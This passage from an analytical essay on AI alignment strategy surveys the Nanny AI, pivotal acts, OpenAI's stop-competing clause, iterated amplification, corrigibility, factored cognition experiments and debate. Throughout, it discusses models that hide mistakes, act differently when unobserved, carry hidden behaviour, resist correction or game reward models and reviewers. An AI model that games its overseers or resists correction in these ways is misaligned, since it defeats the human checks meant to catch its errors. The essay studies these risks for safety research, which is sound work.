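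*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the point much more strongly. It grants that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems on the way would be quite bad, because extracting some of the brain's capabilities is easier than copying a whole person. It adds that most research programmes that make any progress would stop in that range.

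The percentages are guesses, but the asymmetry behind them is plausible. A rough idea of how the brain learns could be enough to improve a learning program, but it would not be enough to emulate a loyal colleague. To answer the objection, a supporter would have to find research that helps emulation much more than it helps brain-like AI. Salamon asked which would speed up more but did not answer the question.

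Capable AI arrived without either. The leading systems learn from text and other data rather than by copying a person's brain. Developers can still run them fast and in many copies, so the same calculation of how much research a lead allows applies to them, with the same bottlenecks. But they lack the track record of a particular person, which was Salamon's main reason for trusting emulations. Salamon also mentioned the reverse order, in which a partly controlled AGI produces emulations, which then build a more sophisticated AGI. That order is still possible, but the developer would first need to trust the AGI's work.

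### AI that buys time for people

Other writers wanted to use an AI to hold back dangerous technology while people did the thinking. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI, proposed an "AI Nanny". He wondered in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) whether it might be the best way to reach a singularity "according to our values". *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) gives a fuller version, in which the Nanny is a mildly superhuman intelligence with surveillance powers. It would prevent a singularity, either forever or until people better understood how to bring one about in a good way, and would protect people from the destructive uses of nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

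Nobody would have to race a rival once a Nanny AI was in charge. TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg explain in *Nanny AI* that the delay could end at a set time or when certain conditions were met, and that people would use it to reflect on their values and build a friendly AI. The research could take a century at human speed.

But the developers would need to trust the Nanny before they had that century. *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Muehlhauser and Salamon that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly AI. The objection keeps much of its force even if a Nanny needs to know only what to prevent, which is less than knowing what an ideal future contains. A machine with a worldwide surveillance network and the power to act on what it finds has to tell a dangerous laboratory from a harmless one, use no more force than necessary,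 and give up control at the end. A system that only writes research papers can be useful even if it is much less trustworthy.

MIRI imagined a more limited machine in *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update*. It distinguished an "acute risk period", during which somebody might build a catastrophic AI, from a later stable period, when people could work out the rest without hurry. Its staff thought that if things went well, it would most likely be because developers built a "minimal aligned AGI" and used it to end the acute risk. The timing mattered because MIRI's senior staff had recently concluded that AGI was likely to come sooner than they had thought, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy*.

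*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that "minimal" in the phrase "minimal aligned" describes the system's capabilities, which should be the least that can end the acute risk period. Some readers had taken the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers should do as little alignment work as they could and then deploy. The same piece adds that MIRI was not planning to build such a system. MIRI hoped to clear up its own confusion about alignment so that whoever did build AGI could choose a design that was easier to align.

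Yudkowsky and others at MIRI use the term "pivotal act" for an action that would end the acute risk. The AI would carry out a bounded task without having to decide what sort of future people ought to have. Yudkowsky's example of a bounded task is putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. This would require extraordinary technical skill but very little knowledge of human values.

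Still, a task that stops every other developer is unlikely to be harmless, and a system able to carry it out could do great damage if it had the wrong goal. People would first have to align a powerful system themselves to gain time to solve the rest of the problem. Delegating the research to AI requires less of the first system, at least where people can check its answers, but leaves the developer with only the time its lead provides.

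Rivals may also react to the leader's plans. In the race model, enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's success. If the leader announces that it will use its AI to shut the others down, they have more reason to dislike its success, and the leader can maintain less safety. If its lead is 0.3 and the announcement raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety it can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Announcing a shutdown meant to give everybody more time could therefore leave the leader with less time to prepare for it.

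MIRI scaled back its alignment research ambitions while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022, as *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* recounts. In 2023 it turned towards policy. It still wanted to end the acute risk period, but now hoped that governments would do so by forestalling dangerous systems.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A follower can lengthen the leader's lead by dropping out of the race. OpenAI made a conditional promise to do this in its Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In it, OpenAI expressed concern that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even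 chance of success in the next two years".

In the race model, such a promise could let the leader take more precautions. Suppose enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.5 ahead of the third. The leader can raise its safety level only to 0.1 without risking its lead. If the second team drops out, the limit rises to 0.5, even if that team does nothing else to help. But the leader has to believe the promise when it chooses its precautions. If it expects the second team to break the promise, it will still keep its safety level low.

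The clause leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious, and would estimate the chances of the rival's project succeeding, even though the rival might keep its progress secret. The clause does not apply when OpenAI is ahead, and it does not commit OpenAI to slow down and use a lead for safety.

The promise was in doubt within about a year. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes an inquiry by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into OpenAI's chief executive, and thezvi quotes the inquiry at length in *OpenAI #16*. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of its rival Anthropic, had put keeping this clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman had agreed. As OpenAI was closing its 2019 investment deal with Microsoft, Amodei found that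 a new provision let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. He recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud.

This account comes mainly from a man who now runs a competing company. A veto on mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from halting its own project or lending its researchers to another. But it meant that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to merge with a rival, the most thorough way of assisting one, and it gave other developers a reason to doubt the promise.

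*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides OpenAI, leaves out the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared, so it is unclear whether they replace it. In the closest passage in the new principles, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean several developers slowing down together, but the passage doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular action or state what would trigger one.

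In November 2026, OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* argued for shared standards and proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI as preferring a market in which many companies succeed to a race with a "sole winner". It also quotes OpenAI's reason for shared standards, which is that without them, more careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage.

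In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. If AI did most of the research and a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, six weeks would yield as much research as humans alone would do in a little over a year.

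OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. In the race model, better information about capabilities usually makes rivals less careful if they have made no agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could agree to take more care than they otherwise would, and warned that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

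## Iterated amplification: many copies of a weak assistant oversee a stronger one

In Armstrong's chain, each system has to judge a successor more capable than itself. Paul Christiano, who had earlier asked whether people could use a hostile AI safely, proposed having a person work with many copies of the current system to train the successor. This team is slow and expensive to run, but it should be more capable than the successor.

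Christiano described a first version, called ALBA, in February 2016. A person trains an agent to choose the actions the person would immediately rate highest. The agent then takes part in a slower process that makes better decisions, perhaps by splitting a problem among copies of itself. This process replaces the person and trains the next agent. Each agent seeks only a high rating for its next action, so it considers distant consequences only as far as its trainer does.

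A later name, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), describes the two steps. Amplification gets better answers from an agent by having many copies of it work on parts of a question. Distillation trains one fast model to imitate the slow team. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 scenario features the company Magma, summarised the scheme in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. If H is a person and Aₙ is the agent after n rounds, then

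Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

Cotra compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. A neural network suggests moves, a search uses the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search will choose. One difference is that in Go the winner is determined by the rules, while in IDA only the person's judgement determines what counts as a good answer.

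### One question, two rounds

Suppose H wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes. A₀ is too weak to answer this. It has only learned from H how to read one transcript of a model's work and report whether the model made a mistake and, if so, admitted it.

1. **Amplify.** H narrows the question to programming and collects 100 transcripts from a model that learned by the new method and 100 from one that learned by the old. Each of 200 copies of A₀ reads one transcript. H compares the totals and writes a short answer.
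2. **Distill.** H and the copies answer many other questions of this size, about different models and different kinds of work. A₁ learns to answer such questions directly.
3. **Amplify.** H returns to the original question with ten copies of A₁. Some compare the two methods on programming, arithmetic and summaries. One compares them when the models believe that nobody will check their work, and another looks for innocent explanations of any difference. H weighs up their reports.
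4. **Distill.** A₂ learns from many investigations like this one to answer the original kind of question by itself.

In the third step, each copy of A₁ does the work that took 200 copies of A₀ in the first step, so the team does the work of 2,000 copies of A₀. The growth is exponential. If A₀ is as able as one person and H uses ten copies in each round, A₁ does the work of 11 people, A₂ the work of 111, and A₅ the work of 111,111.

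A₂ does not have to repeat the team's steps and may find a quicker way to reach the same answers. That makes it fast enough to be useful, but it also means nobody can read the team's reasoning in it.

### Four premises

The scheme produces a capable system that people can trust only if all of these are true:

1. A person can split hard questions into parts that the current agent can answer, and can put the answers together.
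2. If every member of the team is trying to do what the person wants, so is the team as a whole.
3. Distillation preserves this in the fast model.
4. Errors do not build up over the rounds.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the first premise with the example of defending a computer network. A person may be unable to do the whole job, but can divide it into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might combine. The person can also do the smallest pieces, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

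Dividing a task among copies doesn't have to be efficient. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out that even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the next agent still has something to learn. They add that the copies can work one after another and that there are no office politics to manage.

But the gains also have to continue. If performance improves by 10 per cent each round, it roughly doubles in seven rounds. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the previous one, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Cotra's summary therefore includes a stronger assumption, that some people are above a threshold of general ability and, with enough assistants, memory and time, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

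Cotra wants distillation to use narrow training methods, such as imitation, that introduce no new behaviour. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes outer alignment, whether the training objective is the right one, from inner alignment, whether the trained model pursues that objective. Amplification mainly addresses outer alignment, by giving the successor better answers to learn from. A model could still learn to give those answers while pursuing a different objective, and stop giving them when its situation changed.

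The fourth premise matters because the successor never sees the correct answer to a hard question. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes how the user combines the answers to simpler questions into a guess, and the successor trains on that guess as if it were correct. Suppose every question splits into two and A₀ gets 99 per cent of the smallest questions right. After six levels of splitting, an answer depends on 64 of these. If errors are independent and a single one spoils the result, the final answer is right with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53. If A₀ gets 99.9 per cent of the smallest questions right, the probability is about 0.94.

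Training may remove some random errors, because a model that sees thousands of mostly correct answers can learn the rule behind them. But the model would copy a systematic error. If A₀ always takes a confident tone as a sign that a model isn't hiding anything, A₁ will learn to do the same, and H will see ten reports that agree because they share the same error.

### Why roughly corrigible might be good enough

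The first agent will not understand exactly what H wants, and its successors could drift further away. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano argued that the chain might correct this drift by itself. He used the word "corrigible" in a very broad sense, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. His argument runs as follows:

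1. An agent will generally prefer to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors will inherit the distortion.
2. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences.
3. Even an agent with only a rough idea of those preferences can tell that the overseer would like the next agent to have a better one.
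4. So a roughly corrigible agent helps to make its successor more corrigible, and small errors shrink over time.

Christiano compared such a chain to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. His agents only have to start close enough to being safe, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's had to prove that their successors were safe.

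To see how much this could help, suppose that each round adds 0.01 to the error in an agent's idea of what the overseer wants, on some scale. Without correction, an initial error of 0.08 grows to 0.18 after ten rounds. If each agent also helps remove half of the error it inherits from its predecessor, the error falls towards 0.02. But this works only while the agents cooperate. If agents with an error above 0.3 resist correction, a chain that starts above that level may never recover.

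Christiano had a good reason to think developers could start close enough. An agent needs very little knowledge of human values to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press its off switch, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He also thought recognising a plan as deceptive was much easier than inventing it.

That seems right, but a system may know that its overseer would object to a lie and lie anyway. Christiano's argument assumes that training has already produced an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. He said that most of his discussion applied to situations like those in training, and that learned corrigibility was not enough to protect against failures in other situations.

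The argument also excludes an agent that shares people's long-term goals and accepts correction only as a means to those goals. A slight difference in goals would give that agent a reason to resist correction.

Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways once it became more intelligent. Christiano replied that this treats corrigibility as a principle the AI might reconsider, whereas he expected it to shape how the AI reasoned in the first place. Evidence from weak systems cannot settle this, since both expected that a weak system might behave well.

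### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI tested the loop on five small problems that a computer can easily solve. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the system must find where a given item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To apply the rule 20 times, the system can find where the item goes after ten applications, then apply the rule ten more times from there. Another problem is to find the length of the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The other three are to work out a variable from a series of definitions, find the tree to which a point belongs, and add up a function's values over every input that matches a pattern.

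A short program took the person's place and split each question into parts. A second neural network learned to imitate the program's choices, so the researchers could consult the program less often. The main network learned from answers that its own copies and the imitator had put together. It could look up single facts about a problem, but it was never given the correct answer to a whole question. Christiano and colleagues compared it with a network that learned directly from correct answers.

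| | Learning from correct answers | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What the teacher provides | Tens of millions of correct answers | 6,000 to 24,000 decisions about splitting a question, depending on the problem |
| Training steps | Baseline | At worst, modestly more |
| Computation per question | Baseline | About twice as much |

With amplification, the agent learned all five tasks. The team it imitated was always more accurate than the agent alone. At each level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than the agent was one level lower, because the team needed several correct answers at once. Both the team's work and the agent's imitation of it therefore introduced errors, but too few to stop the learning.

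Some errors in these problems were easy to catch, however. In the shortest-route problem, the splitting program checks that the proposed next point is connected to the starting point, and returns a question mark if it is not. Alignment research often has no such check. If a copy of A₁ reports that it found no innocent explanation for a result, H cannot tell from the report whether the copy looked hard enough.

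The experiment supports the limited but useful claim that the loop can be stable even when no outside measure of success guides it. Christiano and colleagues say it provides no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, because a program did the splitting. It also provides little evidence about whether distillation preserves alignment. A network that finds routes between 64 points has no use for a hidden aim, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a system that could benefit from one.

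### Splitting questions among people

The non-profit Ought studied whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces that make sense on their own, an approach it called factored cognition. Someone solving one piece of a physics problem should not need to know the whole problem, or even that it concerns physics. People can stand in for future AI systems here because the question is how well the work divides.

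Ought's *progress update* of July 2018 reported only informal experiments in which a single person did all the splitting. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a larger test that ran from September to November 2018. Each participant worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed their code and notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The teams solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

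One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The ten-minute limit was there because a system that learns by imitation needs many examples, and researchers can collect far more examples of ten minutes' work than of ten years' work.

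The relay was too hard a test in one respect. Amplification only requires a team of ten-minute workers to do better than one person with ten minutes, not one person with all afternoon. A team meets that standard when it solves a problem no one could solve in a single turn. But the relay was too easy in another respect, because players could read the whole problem and all the notes, while in a strict test most of them would have seen only one piece. Goldhaber concluded that the experiment did little to settle the larger question, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software might explain the results.

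In a later experiment, Ought asked people to judge short arguments about film reviews. Each person saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. This method exposed some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had only one to five steps. Ought considered the method brittle in that form and thought better instructions and more kinds of evidence would help.

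These results are discouraging but not decisive, because Ought tended to choose ambitious tasks, where failure had many possible explanations. The results do suggest that dividing up the work is itself a skilled job, which a person would have to do well thousands of times before a model could learn it.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky wrote down his doubts about Christiano's proposal in March 2018, and MIRI published them, with Christiano's replies in between, as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Christiano agreed that all the difficulties were real. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard these were to overcome and whether MIRI's more theoretical research offered a way around them.

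Yudkowsky began with the premise that a team is aligned if its members are. He pictured a bureaucracy whose members each work for one day and pass messages along without seeing the whole. They know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They might do it by following rules that together amount to a more capable program, but then none of them would understand the invention or be able to tell whether the program was using it for good or ill.

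Christiano answered that he was not relying on aligned parts to guarantee an aligned whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific pressures that push a system towards unwanted results. He wanted to begin with agents free of such pressures and combine them in ways that add none. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still unknowingly carry out a harmful search. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he suggested looking for simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

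His condition is easy to break by accident. If H asks 10,000 copies to draft a report and accepts the most convincing one, H selects for whatever convinces H, including mistakes that H is bad at noticing, even if every copy is honest. Asking the copies to check a single report would be safer but may produce fewer good ideas.

Yudkowsky thought the most interesting part of the scheme was its use of imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person's behaviour is as trustworthy as the person. But imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. So an AI that could imitate people faithfully enough would already be very powerful, and developers would have to trust it before the scheme could begin.

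A less exact imitation might have hidden behavior. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Tests can show that the program solves the cube, but they can't easily rule out that it does something else too.

Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He hoped to catch hidden behaviour through "informed oversight", in which a more capable overseer can examine the inner workings of the agent it judges. He also needed ways to find the rare situations in which an agent would behave badly. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either turned out to be impossible.

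This reply makes amplification depend on two further unsolved problems. Amplification provides an overseer more capable than the agent, but that overseer may still be unable to read a neural network's billions of numbers. Christiano answered the complaint that the first step is already too dangerous by proposing that developers maintain alignment from the beginning, while systems were weak, so that the gap between the overseer and the system in training was always small. This works only if a model too weak to be dangerous can imitate well enough to start the loop.

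Yudkowsky concluded, in a version of the circularity objection, that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless developers already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because the idea at least addressed a real difficulty.

*Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 competition for objections to iterated amplification, awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for arguments about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. The problem comes directly from splitting questions up, because an agent asked only to improve one paragraph may not notice that it is helping to deceive somebody, even if it might have noticed after seeing the whole task.

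### Armstrong on alignment and ability

Armstrong thought ALBA might be good in practice but had a flaw in principle. ALBA starts with an aligned agent and makes it more capable while keeping it aligned, which assumes that "aligned" has a meaning independent of how capable the agent is.

Suppose a person trains an agent with a reward that matches human happiness in all ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people thought to test. The agent passes the same reward on to a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over and push the world into circumstances that nobody considered, where the reward no longer matches human happiness. Its predecessor would have approved because they share exactly the same goal, so the failure came entirely from the increase in ability.

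Christiano replied that he called an agent "aligned" if it was doing its best to do what people want. By that standard, an agent that gives its successor a reward that would plainly lead to disaster has either failed to try or made a mistake. Christiano thought an AI could try to help people without knowing what they ultimately want, just as a person can try to help a stranger. He treated bad behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances as a separate problem, that of making machine learning reliable.

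The reply saves the definition but does not make Armstrong's case any less likely, and Armstrong was not persuaded that the problems could be separated so neatly. A developer who tests agents only at their current level of ability could see the same results from an agent that is trying to help and one that has learned Armstrong's reward. The two would act differently only once they were powerful enough to create circumstances that the tests left out.

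### Safety without a delay

Christiano wanted a safe system to be competitive, meaning that it should do the same work about as well and as cheaply as an unsafe one. His slides *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) start with a "benchmark AI", which is whatever system developers can build without regard to alignment. The task is to build an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the technology improves. Otherwise, he warned, developers will have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

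Amplification has a good chance of meeting this standard once training is over, because the finished agent is a neural network like any other. Hubinger considers the resources needed for training separately from the quality of the finished system, and Cotra left open how many resources training would need. In the 2018 experiment, amplification increased computation by about a factor of two, but those problems needed no human labour.

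In the race model, a careful developer can keep its lead only if amplification doesn't slow training too much. Suppose the developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival, cannot buy more computers, and would need six months to train an ordinary system. If amplification doubles the training time, the developer finishes with six months of its lead left. If amplification makes training take ten times as long, training lasts five years, and the rival overtakes the developer long before the end.

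Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky would consider an overhead of about twenty to one, but not a million to one. He also thought it very plausible that making a system safe would add two years to its development.

These estimates lead to different strategies. If Yudkowsky is right, somebody has to gain two years, through a large lead or an agreement to wait. Christiano did not expect leading developers to have that much extra time. He thought the first very capable systems would appear in a world already full of AI that was almost as good. His scheme was therefore meant to make safety take so little extra effort that a developer would need little or no delay.

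Amplification gave the later plans a method of bootstrapping but not a slowdown. The two work well together, because a developer with a lead has time to repeat a distillation that went wrong. The developer might also use the extra months to run larger teams and check more of their work, which would delay the finished system but make it easier to trust.

### After the first experiments

In 2018, OpenAI described the idea as being in its "very early stages" and planned to replace the splitting program with people. Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him about AI risk. Ought's interests also shifted. *Ought*, a wiki page about the organisation, lists an April 2022 essay called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. The title expresses the idea that people should judge the steps of a system's reasoning and not just its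 results. This keeps one attractive feature of factored cognition without requiring people to solve everything in tiny pieces.

The corrigibility argument has outlasted the training loop. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, accepts that nearly corrigible systems would help people make them more corrigible. But he denies that corrigibility will emerge automatically from Christiano's approach of training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work has followed up on his own proposal. Other researchers have trained simple agents to show a related kind of corrigibility in two gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

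In March 2026, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* separated the two halves of Christiano's programme. It expressed long-standing doubt that the amplification algorithms would work very well, but said it was still worth asking whether developers could build an agent that does only what its supervisors would want. Such an agent could be useful for alignment research even if it never trained a successor. But without amplification, its developers would need some other way to judge research they could not produce themselves.

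## Whether research is easier to check than to do

A company that has AI systems do its alignment research must decide which of their results to believe. Most of the plans assume that people, perhaps with help from AI, can recognise good alignment work that they could not have produced themselves. For these plans to work, people must accept enough good work to make progress and reject nearly all the bad work, including bad work that looks good.

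The usual argument is that producing an answer requires a search and checking one does not. Suppose somebody wants a round trip that visits each of a hundred towns exactly once, using only existing roads. With known methods, the time needed to find one can grow exponentially with the number of towns, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it on the map. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the difference is how much work the search takes. Computer scientists call the problems a computer can solve quickly P, and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Most believe that NP includes problems outside P, though nobody has proved it.

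Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that evaluation is easier than production for many tasks, and Leike's 2022 plan for automated alignment research relies on the same idea. The 2018 paper admits exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can take as much work as finding it. It argues that evaluation becomes easier than production again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. That seems right for good explanations, but writing a misleading one may take much less effort than recognizing that it is misleading.

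Checking may also take too long, even if it is easier than doing the research. If a theory of alignment would take a team fifty years to develop and ten years to check, a company with nine months to spare would not have time for either.

### A proof, an experiment and an argument

How well people can check alignment research depends on what kind of research it is.

Suppose an AI proves that a filter records every message it lets through from another system. A simple program can check the proof, as in Omohundro's plan, but people still have to confirm that the theorem describes the filter they will run and covers every way a message could get out.

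Suppose the AI reports an experiment in which a new training method halved how often a model hid its mistakes. A team can read the code, repeat the training, and count the hidden mistakes on test cases that the AI has never seen. This takes computing power and perhaps weeks of work, but little trust in the AI. Even if the result holds up, the method might not work on a more capable model.

Finally, suppose the AI argues that a model trained to follow people's short-term wishes will still accept correction when it is far more capable than they are. No program can check this, and no experiment can settle it until such models exist. Expert judgement is a weak check too. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who were among the people best placed to judge such an argument, disagreed about nearly the same question in 2018, though each could follow the other's reasoning.

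A company would need all three kinds of work. The proof about the filter matters only if somebody has a good argument that recording every message is enough to keep the system under control.

### What a checker lets through

Even a checker that is usually right may be of little use when good ideas are rare. Suppose AI systems propose a million research ideas, of which 1 in 1,000 is good. The checker passes 90 per cent of the good ideas and 1 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 900 good ideas and 9,990 bad ones, so only about 8 per cent of the ideas that pass are good. Ten million proposals would yield ten times as many of each without changing the share.

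| Change to the example | Share of passed ideas that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The checker passes every good idea | 9% |
| The checker passes 0.1% of bad ideas | 47% |
| The checker passes 0.01% of bad ideas | 90% |
| 1 idea in 100 is good | 48% |

The rate at which the checker passes bad ideas matters most. The ratio of good to bad ideas among those that pass is the original ratio multiplied by

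(share of good ideas passed) / (share of bad ideas passed).

The top of this fraction can rise only from 0.9 to 1, while the bottom can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Losing some good ideas also matters less when a system can easily produce more. If a stricter checker passes 10 per cent of good ideas and 0.001 per cent of bad ones, about 91 per cent of the ideas that pass are good.

A second checker with the same error rates would raise the share of good ideas among those passed from 8 to 89 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. The share would rise to only 14 per cent if the second checker passed half of the bad ideas that the first had passed. Two AI models trained on similar data could easily pass the same bad ideas.

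The calculation also assumes fixed error rates, but they can get worse when a system is trained to get high ratings from the checker. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned to play an Atari video game by maximising the score from a fixed model of human preferences. As training went on, the agent's score from the model rose while its real score in the game collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly. An AI researcher trained on its reviewers' approval could similarly learn to write papers that they wrongly approve.

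### Assistants that help judge the next system

In reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to get a high score from the model. If the user keeps giving feedback during training, the model can learn to penalise some of the tricks the agent discovers, but only if the user notices them.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed while most of them were at DeepMind, helps with this. The user first trains agent A₁, without assistance, on a task that people can judge. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, which helps the user judge A₃, and so on. The assistants might summarise long documents, solve parts of a problem, or examine the inner workings of the agent in training. The method is a form of iterated amplification in which the user divides up the evaluation of the work rather than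 the work itself. Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps judge.

In one example from Leike and colleagues, an agent performs experiments and writes a research paper. Another agent reviews whether the experiments were sound, whether the paper is clear and novel, and whether it reports the results accurately. The researchers note that peer reviewers routinely assess research that took much more work to produce than to review. However, peer reviewers seldom repeat the experiments. They mostly assume that the authors did what they describe, and a company could not make that assumption about an AI system it doesn't yet trust.

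The assistants also have to cover every part of the evaluation between them. If they check the code, the statistics and the prose, but nobody checks whether the test cases were too easy, the next agent can earn approval by choosing easy ones. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for parts the proposal leaves out.

The paper does not name alignment research as a task for these agents, though its academic example would cover it. It comes closer in a remark about a different method, where agents that imitate people might act as "research assistants" and "help scale up other alignment efforts".

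### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems expose each other's errors. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training should teach both systems to be honest, because a dishonest one would keep losing.

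"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument. If both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best reply at every step, so the outcome is evidence about the arguments they left out.

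A comparison with complexity classes shows how much this could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. Let H be a check the judge can do quickly on a question q. The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| What the judge does | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks a proposed solution | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Hears a solution and one objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
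| Hears a debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ is an example. Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. A judge who can add, subtract and test whether that number is prime can then settle the question, even though nobody could examine all 2¹⁰⁰ numbers.

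The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. In the example, Bob can win only if he knows which half contains the error.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested a simple debate with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal and could not lie about them.

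| | Judge sees random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit in advance | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 59.4% correct | 88.9% correct | 74.4% correct |
| 4 pixels | 48.2% correct | 85.2% correct | 59.7% correct |

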